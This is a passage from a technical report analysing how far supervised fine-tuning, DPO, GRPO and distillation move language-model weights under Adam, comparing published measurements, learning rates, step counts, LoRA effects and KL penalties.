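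None of this applies to SGD, whose steps are proportional to the gradient. If the gradient is clipped to a norm of 1, one SGD step moves the model by a distance of at most η. An Adam step that changes each of 7 billion weights by η moves the model by η√(7 billion), or about 84,000η. SGD therefore needs a much higher learning rate to move the model as far. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that SGD without clipping has no upper limit on its step size, but they ran no experiments with it.

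### Training for longer

According to the two formulas, training for ten times as many steps should multiply the distance by 10 if the gradients point in the same direction and by about 3.2 if they are noise.

Over very short runs, the distance appears to grow with the square root of the number of steps, as it would if each step were in a random direction. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, counted how many weights had changed after each of the first four steps of reinforcement learning. They rounded the weights to 16 bits before counting, which hides small changes, so the share of changed weights should rise roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Between the first and fourth steps, it rose from 0.58% to 1.16% in bf16 and from 4.65% to 9.21% in FP16, a finer 16-bit format. Both shares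 roughly doubled, which matches the square root of four. However, Adam's first few steps are unusual because its running averages include few past gradients, and four steps are too few to reveal a weak but consistent movement in one direction.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tracked the update norm for longer. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, refuse them, or do ordinary useful tasks. They ran each combination of model and goal five times and measured the update after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The norm grew substantially for all three goals, so its growth doesn't depend on teaching the model one particular behaviour. Going from 10 to 200 steps should multiply the norm by about 4.5 if the steps point in random directions and by 20 if they all point the same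 way.

These formulas are only a loose guide to that experiment because its standard setup used LoRA. LoRA freezes the original matrix W, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor, to W. Adam's step size applies to the entries of A and B, so the change to W depends on both matrices and the scaling factor.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. Each run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and made three passes through its data in batches of 128, so the runs lasted about 122, 305, 609 and 1,219 steps. For each matrix, they compared the 256 strongest output directions before and after training and took the cosines of the angles where the two sets agreed least. They did not report the norm of the update.

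The average cosine fell from 0.976 (about 13 degrees) in the shortest run to 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889 (about 21, 25 and 27 degrees) in the longer ones. For a small update, the angle should be roughly proportional to the update's size, so a tenfold increase in steps appears to have multiplied the movement by a little more than 2, which is closer to √10 than to 10.

The flattening at the end may not be real. When Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to the weights, the longest run's score changed by 0.017, more than the 0.014 difference between the two longest runs. The longer runs also used more distinct training examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

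Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, isolate the effect of the number of steps. They trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter research model, on the same mathematics data for either 2 or 32 epochs (full passes through the data). They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ without decay and turned off weight decay. The longer run took 16 times as many steps, so the formulas predict a distance between 4 and 16 times as large.

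Their plots of the individual weight changes show moderate, fairly even changes after 2 epochs and much larger ones after 32, with sharp spikes where a few weights moved very far. The mixed formula would produce such spikes if a minority of weights had consistent gradients while the rest received mostly noise. The training loss fell from 0.111 after 2 epochs to 0.002 after 32. Under Adam, the weights can keep moving even when the model fits the data almost perfectly, because smaller gradients do not by themselves produce smaller steps.

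Liu and colleagues then trained both models with the same GRPO recipe at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The overtrained model had much larger gradients throughout, yet its weights moved less. This would be strange under SGD, but Adam mostly cancels out the size of the gradients. The overtrained model may have moved less because its gradients disagreed more from batch to batch, though the researchers did not measure this. They describe the model as having lost plasticity, the ability to keep improving with further training.

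GRPO also helped the overtrained model less, raising its average score across eight benchmarks by 4.9 points instead of 7.9. Some of the extra distance from SFT seems to have been harmful. When the researchers averaged the overtrained weights with the base model's, exactly halving their distance from the base, GRPO brought the average score to 17.0 instead of 14.9. The model with 2 epochs of SFT also reached 17.0.

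Released reinforcement learning models allow a rougher comparison. DeepScaleR and a Nemotron model from Nvidia both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Qi and colleagues measured relative weight changes of 0.001 for DeepScaleR and 0.005 for the Nemotron model, which was trained for longer. Allowing for rounding, the Nemotron model moved between 3 and 11 times as far. If the movement were all random noise, distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so Nemotron would have needed at least 9 times as many steps at the same learning rate. The larger change is consistent with longer training, but because the two models were developed separately, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from duration.

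### How straight is the path?

The weights should keep moving in the same direction if the gradients at different steps point the same way, and wander if the gradients are noise. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, tested this by saving a checkpoint after each of 500 GRPO steps for three Qwen models trained on mathematics problems.

For each weight matrix, a single direction was fitted to all the updates from the start of training to each later checkpoint. This direction is a matrix of changes the same size as the weight matrix, and a coefficient gives the model's position along it at each step. Models rebuilt using only these directions kept nearly all of the accuracy gained in training. The coefficient also grew almost linearly with the number of steps. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a straight line explained more than 98% of the coefficient's variance for most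 matrices.

The 98% linear fit is weaker evidence for ηT over η√T than it looks, because the researchers chose the direction after seeing the whole path. That direction points largely toward the path's endpoint, and even a random walk makes fairly steady progress toward its own endpoint. For a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions, the coefficient follows the curve sin(πt/2T), and a straight line explains about 96% of that curve's variance, only slightly less than for the observed paths.

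Their extrapolation experiment is much better evidence of a consistent pull, because the first 75 steps of a random walk don't predict where the next 425 will go. Wei and colleagues used the first 75 steps of the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run to find the direction and fit the line, then extended the line to step 500. The predicted model solved 71.6% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the model actually trained for 500 steps and 48.2% for the starting model. Extending the line only to step 100 gave 67.8%, so going further in the same direction kept helping.

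The method also worked for the two larger models, matching full training on Qwen3-4B-Base (85.6% versus 85.5%) and coming close on Qwen3-8B-Base (87.4% versus 88.5%). However, similar accuracy doesn't show that the predicted weights were close to those from full training, and the researchers describe the full path through weight space as curved.

The mixed formula allows both a nearly straight main direction and a small total distance. If *a* is 0.05, then 500 steps produce 25η of consistent movement and about 22η of noise. The total is about 34η, a fifteenth of the 500η that perfect agreement would give. The useful movement in reinforcement learning would then grow linearly with the number of steps, as in the ηT formula, but at a small fraction of the maximum rate. Keeping 5 or 10 directions in the extrapolation instead of 1 lowered accuracy at the predicted step 500 by about a point, which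 suggests that much of the remaining movement was noise.

### Raising the learning rate

For a fixed number of steps, both formulas predict that doubling the learning rate doubles the distance, as long as the gradients behave the same way. But developers often care about the distance at a given level of performance. A higher learning rate can reach that level in fewer steps, so its effect on the distance is less obvious.

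Nazemi and colleagues made this comparison, but they measured drift in the model's outputs, not its weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems using a variant of GRPO. Their training program kept a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounded it to 16 bits to run the model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model learned more slowly in bf16 than in FP16 because bf16's coarser rounding hid more of the small weight changes.

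Doubling the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ let the bf16 model improve about as fast as the FP16 model. But once the average reward passed 0.7, the bf16 model's KL divergence from the reference model was about 1.5 times the FP16 model's at the same reward. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random while favoring the closer value, closed the gap at the original learning rate and kept the drift close to that of FP16.

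The mixed formula offers a possible explanation for the extra drift. If the reward depends on the consistent movement, aηT, then doubling η achieves the same reward in half as many steps. The consistent movement is unchanged, but the square of the noise, roughly η²T, doubles. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it should rise by a factor between 1 (if there is no noise) and 2 (if there is only noise). The measured factor of 1.5 is within this range. This is only a consistency check, since the two runs also used different number formats.

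Stability limits how high developers can set the learning rate. In their GRPO experiments, Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The limit depends on the setup, and Nazemi and colleagues still saw faster learning at rates up to 8 × 10⁻⁶. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, noise alone would take about 50,000 steps to produce a relative change of 5.6%, the median for SFT in released models. Miahi and Belilovsky also compared several learning rates, but they recorded how many weights changed at each rate, not how far they moved.

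Published training settings vary more than the usual contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning suggests. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) lists its settings for SFT, PPO and DPO.

| Study | Training | Learning rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻⁵ | 122 to 1,219 steps |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT, EvoLM-4B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 or 32 epochs |
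| Bao and colleagues | SFT with LoRA, four models | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 steps |
| Li and colleagues | SFT, Pythia-1.4B | 10⁻⁶ | 3 epochs |
| Li and colleagues | DPO, Pythia-1.4B | 10⁻⁶ | 3 epochs |
| Li and colleagues | PPO, Pythia-1.4B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 epochs |
| Li and colleagues | SFT, DPO and PPO, Llama-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 epochs |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | GRPO, five models | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 400 steps |

For Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, Li and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for PPO as for SFT. For Llama-7B, they used the same very low rate, 2 × 10⁻⁸, for all three methods. Their SFT data had about 100,000 examples and each step used at least 8, so three epochs took at most 37,500 steps. For that many steps, the noise estimate is a relative change of about 0.02%. If every step moved each weight in the same direction, the change would still be less than 4%. The noise estimate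 for the 400 GRPO steps in the last row is 0.3%, about 15 times that of this SFT run.

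## Do SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning still differ when training settings are matched?

SFT usually moves a model's weights much further than DPO or reinforcement learning does, but developers tend to run it at a higher learning rate and on text that the model did not write. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers have to start from the same checkpoint and keep the other settings equal. The comparisons in this section only partly do this. As the settings get closer, the gap in distance tends to shrink, while differences in direction shrink less.

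*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model with SFT and with GRPO. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with DPO, GRPO and several variants of SFT. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) kept the method fixed and varied the source of the training text. *Sparse but Critical* also measured SFT and RLVR starting from the same base models.

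| Comparison | Size of update | Learning rate | Steps | Training text | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Jin and colleagues: SFT and GRPO | Norm 7.4 and 0.03 | 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Not listed | Different | Same |
| *Sparse but Critical*: SFT and RLVR, 7B model | Gap ratio 0.0094 and 0.0014 | RLVR 10⁻⁶, SFT not listed | Equal, but one RLVR step is 16 updates | Same amount, different text | None mentioned |
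| Nikolich and colleagues: SFT and online GRPO | Norm 2.84 and 0.30 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ and either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 and 600 | Different | Same |
| Nikolich and colleagues: SFT and DPO | DPO 13 times smaller | 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 each | Same source, 40 times fewer examples for DPO | Same |
| Nikolich and colleagues: SFT and two variants | Norm 2.82 to 3.04 | Same | Same | Same answers, weighted differently | Same |
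| Tang and Yang: student's and teacher's text | Within 12% | Same | Same | Only the writer differs | Same |

### SFT and GRPO from the same start

Zhu, Jin and colleagues found the largest gap when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on mathematics, science, coding and logic. The average update norm was 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for GRPO, a factor of roughly 250. The SFT learning rate was 3.3 times as high. As long as LoRA's randomly initialized matrix has barely moved, the update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the difference in learning rates explains a factor of about 3.3. Even if both LoRA matrices had moved far from their starting values, it would explain at most a factor of 3.3², or about 11.

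That leaves a factor of 22 to 74 to be explained by other differences. The SFT runs used long solutions written by stronger models, while GRPO used the model's own answers, mostly to different problems from those in the SFT data. The paper's training details don't include the number of steps, and a difference in steps could account for much of the remainder. The researchers turned off the KL penalty, so it can't have limited how far GRPO moved the weights.

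The norm of 0.03 is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper, that about 20% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001 under GRPO. The seven matrix types in this model hold about 1.3 billion weights. If LoRA covered all of them, the norm must have been at least

0.00001 × √(0.2 × 1.3 billion) ≈ 0.16,

which would reduce the gap from 250 to no more than 46. Both figures could still be right if one of them covers only some of the weights.

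*Sparse but Critical* reports much smaller gaps between SFT and RLVR. The relative gap ratio after SFT was 2.4 times the ratio after RLVR for Qwen2.5-32B (0.00347 versus 0.00143) and 6.9 times for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.00944 versus 0.00136). Both methods used the same amount of data and the same number of training steps, but each RLVR step in the 7B recipe contains 16 weight updates. If each SFT step contained only one, RLVR moved the weights less despite making 16 times as many updates, and the gap would be wider if both methods made the same number of updates.

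The learning rate could cancel this out. RLVR on the 7B model used 10⁻⁶, and the paper lists no rate for SFT. If SFT used 10⁻⁵, a common choice, we would expect a tenfold gap from the learning rate alone, which is more than either model showed.

Nikolich and colleagues found a norm of 2.84 for SFT and 0.30 for online GRPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training. They say they compared the two at the same learning rate, but SFT used 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the paper gives GRPO's rate as 10⁻⁶ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another.

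The noise estimate for Adam suggests which is right. With LoRA's usual starting values, random gradients produce an update norm of about

sη√(rNT/3),

where s is LoRA's scaling factor, r the inner width of its thin matrices, and N the total number of outputs of the matrices it changes. After allowing for the decaying learning rate, this gives about 0.05 for 600 steps at 10⁻⁶ and 0.55 at 10⁻⁵. Noise alone would have carried the model past 0.30 at the higher rate, so 10⁻⁶ is more likely.

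In that case SFT had five times the learning rate and 1.7 times as many steps. If distance grew in proportion to both, SFT would move the weights 8.3 times as far, close to the measured 9.5. But when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold in their own SFT runs, the distance grew only about threefold. By that standard, the settings explain a factor of about 3, leaving another factor of about 3 to the method and its data.

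The runs also differed in what the model learned. Online GRPO barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (94.0% before and 93.7% after), and the model solved one more of the 30 problems in a harder competition. SFT lowered GSM8K accuracy to 87.6%. GRPO may have moved the weights only a short distance partly because it changed the model's performance so little.

### Different losses on the same answers

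Nikolich and colleagues matched the settings much better when they compared SFT with its close variants. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these answers with several losses, applying LoRA only to the attention matrices. SFT used all the answers, RFT dropped the wrong ones, and RIFT weighted each answer by its reward.

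These three methods produced almost the same update, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.967 to 0.977 and norms within about 7% of each other. A plausible reason is that the teacher's right and wrong answers share most of their wording and style, so removing the wrong ones barely changes the average gradient.

This agreement arose partly because the runs started from the same random LoRA matrices. When the researchers repeated SFT with a different random seed, the cosine between the two SFT updates was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The strongest output direction still agreed almost perfectly (0.99), and models halfway between the two runs performed about as well as either. A low cosine between LoRA runs with different seeds is therefore poor evidence that they learned different things.

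A small change to the loss affected the update's direction more than dropping the wrong answers did. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, so unlikely tokens count for less. Its update had a cosine similarity of only 0.57 with SFT's, even though both methods trained on the same text.

DPO's update was 13 times smaller than SFT's and nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine of about 0.06. However, DPO's learning rate was ten times lower, because training diverged at higher rates. If update size is proportional to learning rate, this leaves a 1.3-fold difference unexplained. In the SFT runs, though, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the update size only threefold. If the same holds for DPO, the unexplained difference is 4.3-fold.

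The methods also had different amounts of data, about 1,800 pairs of answers for DPO and about 75,000 examples for the others. At a batch size of 32, training for 1,000 steps makes about 18 passes through DPO's data but less than half a pass through SFT's.

The nearly right angle between the SFT and DPO weight changes is harder to attribute to the learning rate. SFT runs whose learning rates differed tenfold had weight changes with a cosine of about 0.55, compared with 0.06 between SFT and DPO. A more likely cause is that DPO subtracts the gradient of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. This mostly cancels what the two answers have in common, such as the teacher's general style, whereas SFT spends much of its training on those shared features.

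In a conference abstract, Nikolich and colleagues call DPO "a genuinely different algorithm" and describe the runs as identical in every respect. But in their full paper, they acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of DPO's loss from that of its learning rate, and they leave a matched run for future work.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the source of the training text matters more than the method. They reason that a model needs to change little to learn from text to which it already gives a high probability. For each token, SFT raises the model's score for that token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This strength is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%.

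Measurements by Zhu, Jin and colleagues fit this. The gradient that makes an answer more likely had a norm of about 7.1 for the teacher's text and about 0.1 for the model's own answers. But Adam mostly cancels out the size of the gradient, so small gradients alone don't explain small updates.

The explanation works better if it concerns how much the gradients agree from batch to batch. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights. If the model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the average gradient is

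Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Each batch still gives a nonzero gradient, but it is pure noise, and Adam's steps largely cancel. A teacher's text is different, since every batch pushes the model toward the teacher's way of writing.

Keeping only the correct answers from a model's own samples gives SFT a consistent direction. The average gradient becomes ∇log P, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. At the start of training, this points in the same direction as the gradient of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so SFT on a model's own correct answers should behave much like reinforcement learning.

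Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by looking for cases of SFT on familiar text and DPO on unfamiliar text. They count text as familiar if the model wrote it or had already gone through SFT on the same data. The table gives the share of weights that changed by no more than 0.00001. This share also depends on how the checkpoints round their weights.

| Method | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
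| SFT | 91.2% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own filtered answers), 69.4% (RAFT++, which repeats the filtering during training) | 6.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| DPO | 81.4% (Llama-3.1-8B after SFT) | 7.7% (Zephyr) |

The results vary across the table's columns rather than its rows, which supports the data explanation. SFT on a model's own answers can leave most weights unchanged, so sparse updates are not unique to reinforcement learning. But the runs come from different models and developers, with different settings. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes used public checkpoints because fully controlled experiments would have cost too much.

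The Zephyr result is doubtful for another reason. The paper presents it as DPO without prior SFT, but Zephyr had an SFT stage, which accounts for most of its distance from its base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. If the paper compared Zephyr with Mistral's base model rather than Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, the 7.7% is mostly due to SFT.

The size of the updates suggests that the reported 7.7% of unchanged weights reflects Zephyr's total change from the base model, rather than the change from DPO alone. A weight stored in bf16 usually changes only if training moves it by at least 0.2% to 0.4% of its value. If the weights and their changes both follow bell curves, a relative change of 0.007, the size of Zephyr's DPO update, should leave about 24% of the weights unchanged. A relative change of 0.039, Zephyr's total distance from the base model, should leave about 5% unchanged, which is much closer to the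 reported figure. The paper's table has another DPO run on unfamiliar text, with Llama-3.1-8B, but its 6.8% is identical to the figure for that model's SFT and to the one the paper's text gives for Zephyr, so it may be a copying error.

The data explanation also fits distances less well than it fits sparsity. RAFT and PPO both train on the model's own answers, but in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B models that Qi and colleagues measured, RAFT moved the weights about five times as far as PPO and nearly as far as SFT.

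Tang and Yang provide a more direct test because they changed only which model wrote the training text. A student model learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, in text written either by the student, as in on-policy distillation, or by the teacher. Students learned either new facts, in the form of random lookup tables, or a new skill, working through branching calculations using facts they already knew. All runs for a given model used the same starting point, LoRA setup and learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and runs with the same facts or skill also used the same prompts.

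They also compared two training losses. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The table shows the update norms for the two losses and the two sources of text.

| Model and lesson | Student's text, reverse KL | Teacher's text, reverse KL | Student's text, forward KL | Teacher's text, forward KL |
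|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.64 | 2.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, skill | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, skill | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| OLMo3-7B, facts | 3.08 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| OLMo3-7B, skill | 2.50 | 2.68 | 3.21 | 3.06 |

Training on the student's own text made the update smaller in nine of the twelve comparisons and larger in three, but the difference never exceeded about 12%. The loss mattered more, with forward KL producing updates 7% to 42% larger than reverse KL. What the student was taught could matter even more. Qwen3-4B's weights moved 58% to 88% further when it was trained on facts than when it was trained on the skill, although with reverse KL on its own text it learned only 11% of the facts and solved 77% of the new kinds of calculation.

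This is strong evidence that on-policy text alone does not produce a tiny update, but weaker evidence about ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning. The student and teacher came from the same checkpoint and wrote in the same format, so the teacher's text differed far less from the student's own than DeepSeek-R1's solutions differ from a small model's. Distillation also gives the student a target for every token, while GRPO gives it one reward for a whole answer.

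Tang and Yang also trained students with an exact copy of themselves as the teacher, leaving nothing to learn. The weights still moved by 0.20 to 0.55, or 15% to 25% of the distance in the corresponding real runs, so a small nonzero distance doesn't prove that a model has learned anything. Presumably, rounding errors produced tiny gradients and Adam scaled them up. The LoRA noise formula predicts distances slightly larger than those measured: about 0.4 for Qwen3-4B (measured 0.30 to 0.32), 0.3 for Gemma-2-2B (0.20 to 0.24) and 0.6 for OLMo3-7B (0.48 to 0.55). These updates were also spread over 10 to 13 of LoRA's 16 possible directions, as expected for noise, while the real updates used only about 2 to 4.

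### Advantages that sum to zero

Zhu, Jin and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on how GRPO scores answers. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. An answer's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantages in a group therefore sum to zero.

Let S_k be the gradient that makes answer k more likely, S̄ the average of these gradients over the group, and δ_k = S_k − S̄ the part specific to answer k. Leaving aside clipping, GRPO's gradient is

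g = (1/G) Σ A_k S_k

= (1/G) (S̄ Σ A_k + Σ A_k δ_k)

= (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k.

The mean direction S̄ disappears because the advantages A_k sum to zero. With two right and two wrong answers, for example, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so any component that all four gradients share cancels out. SFT gives every answer the same positive weight, so it keeps the shared component.

The algebra is correct, but subtracting S̄ removes less than it seems to when the model samples answers from its own probabilities. The expected gradient over such answers is already zero, so S̄ is nonzero only because the sample is finite. With 16 independent answers, S̄ accounts for about a sixteenth of the gradients' average squared norm, so subtracting it leaves about 94% of that norm.

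Zhu, Jin and colleagues nevertheless measured a large gradient component shared across answers. The answer-specific part had a norm of about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the whole gradient. This may be because they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which makes answers more predictable than sampling from the model's full probabilities would. Training on any of these answers pushes the model to make its likely tokens even likelier, so their gradients partly overlap.

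Removing the shared part also doesn't guarantee that the weights move less. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the average squared advantage at 1, and Adam then rescales the remaining gradient. The weights move a shorter distance only if the remaining gradients point in less consistent directions from one step to the next.

The researchers also use the zero-sum argument to explain why GRPO updates for different tasks were nearly orthogonal. The cosine between tasks was about 0.00001 for GRPO and at least 0.1 in absolute value for SFT. Two random updates to 1.3 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so the GRPO updates were no more similar than chance would produce. This is consistent with the removal of a shared direction, but also with updates that are mostly noise.

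The zero-sum argument should matter most for text from a teacher, where the shared component is large. Nikolich and colleagues tested this with offline GRPO, which applies group advantages to the teacher's fixed answers. Its update was about 42 degrees from SFT's (a cosine of 0.74), while online GRPO's was almost 89 degrees from it (0.025). They conclude that online GRPO's update differs so much from SFT's because the model samples its own answers, not because of the group-based loss.

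That conclusion may be right, but the offline version adds 0.1 to every advantage, which restores part of the shared direction. In ordinary GRPO, four correct answers to the same question all have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the extra 0.1, the model trains on them as ordinary SFT examples. An offline run without this addition would be a fairer test.

### DPO with random preference labels

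Even a well-matched comparison of methods does not show whether an update reflects what the training was meant to teach. Altaf tested this for DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B. One run used real preference labels, and another swapped a random half of them, which removed any information about which answer was better.

The updates from training on real labels and on half-swapped labels had almost the same shape. Altaf measured their stable rank, which is the squared norm of an update divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. It is low when a few directions dominate. Stable rank was 0.053 of the maximum possible rank with real labels and 0.055 with half of them swapped, compared with 0.436 for random noise. Two runs with real labels but different random seeds differed by about 0.001 on this measure, about half the difference between the real and swapped runs. The strongest direction held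 5.8% of the squared norm with real labels and 5.7% with swapped labels. The real and swapped updates also used the same directions.

DPO's gradient suggests why. For each pair, it is a multiple of

S_preferred − S_rejected,

and swapping the labels reverses its sign. The text of the two answers determines the line along which the pair can move the weights, and the label determines only which way. Measures such as stable rank ignore that sign.

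An update with a few strong directions is therefore not evidence that a model has learned people's preferences, because training on coin flips can concentrate the update as much as useful preference training does. Distinguishing them requires testing how the update affects the model's answers. The same problem arises with SFT, where Altaf found a stable rank of 0.097 after training on instructions and 0.093 after training on Wikipedia articles.

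The DPO control covers only one small model with modest preference training, and stronger training toward the preferred answers might leave a more distinctive pattern. The control also doesn't rule out that another method could read preferences from the weights, particularly one that uses the sign of the changes.

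## Does a stronger KL penalty keep the weights closer?

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. A stronger penalty keeps the outputs closer, but there is little evidence that it keeps the weights much closer. In the only direct comparison, removing the penalty raised the share of changed weights by one percentage point. No published experiment with PPO, GRPO or DPO seems to vary the strength of the penalty and report the norm of the update.

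### Where β enters

Let π be the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The model answers a prompt x with y and receives a reward r(x, y). KL-penalized reinforcement learning maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

Both averages are over answers generated by the model being trained. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

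PPO-based RLHF usually applies β through the reward. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, the program computes the answer's log-probability under the model being trained and under the reference model, multiplies the difference by β, and subtracts the result from the reward. If the model has become four times as likely as the reference to give an answer, the difference is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a β of 0.05 lowers the reward by about 0.07. Some programs adjust β during training. The first RLHF work on language models set a target for the KL divergence and changed β by up to 2% at a time to reach it. In a run like that, β partly reflects how far the outputs have already moved.

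GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. DeepSeekMath's developers used a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04, according to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. The GRPO runs in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) use the same β, but their reference is the model that wrote the latest batch of answers. This slows the change in each round but doesn't pull the model back to where it started.

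DPO has no separate penalty term. Its loss comes from the exact solution of the penalized objective,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z.

DPO puts the model in training in place of π* and treats β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. Z cancels when the loss compares a preferred answer y₁ with a rejected answer y₂ to the same prompt:

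h = log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]

loss = −log σ(βh),

where σ is the logistic function. With β = 0.1, h has to reach about 22 before the implicit rewards favor the preferred answer with 90% probability. With β = 0.5, it only has to reach 4.4. A larger β therefore lets the loss level off after a smaller change in the outputs.

This is a weak constraint on the model as a whole, because h depends only on the difference between the two answers. Both answers could become far less likely without affecting the loss. β also has little influence on the first steps, when h is zero and the gradient is β/2 times the gradient of h. A larger β makes that gradient larger, but Adam mostly cancels out the increase.

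Even in PPO and GRPO, a penalty of the usual size barely limits what the model can learn. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 70 billion when β is 0.04. Answering correctly every time requires a divergence of only log 2 ≈ 0.69, which incurs a penalty of 0.03 and raises the average reward by 0.5. The penalty mainly discourages divergence that doesn't increase the reward.

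### Why the same KL allows different weight distances

The penalty depends on the model's outputs and contains no term for the weights. If Δθ is the update to all the weights, written as one long vector, then for small updates

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π (∇log π)ᵀ over the model's answers. The right-hand side is half the average squared change in an answer's log-probability. The first-order term vanishes because the average of ∇log π is zero, as shown above for a model training on its own unfiltered answers.

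F acts as a curvature. Outputs change faster when the weights move in a direction of higher curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 and no interaction between them.

| Update | Length | KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 |

The first two updates have the same length, but their KL differs by a factor of 10,000. The third is 100 times as long as the first but has the same KL, so a KL penalty would be the same for both.

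Adam makes the penalty even less effective in flat directions. After a parameter with curvature c has moved a distance d, the penalty pulls it back with a gradient of βcd, while the random part of the reward gradient is roughly proportional to √c. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so the pull's effect is proportional to the ratio of the two, which scales as β√c·d. For the same d, this ratio is 100 times smaller for the flat parameter in the example than for the steep one, so the flat parameter can keep drifting with the noise while the penalty holds the steep one in place.

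The curvatures in the example are not extreme. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) estimated the Fisher information for each trainable LoRA entry in Qwen2.5-3B, and the estimates spanned about ten orders of magnitude. They are only a rough guide to F because they came from gradients on a small set of example answers, but the true range would have to be far narrower for KL to work as a measure of weight distance.

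The penalty also takes effect slowly, because its gradient, β F Δθ, is zero when the model equals the reference and grows only as the model moves away from it. In a short run at a low learning rate, the penalty may never become strong enough to affect the distance much.

### Training with and without the penalty

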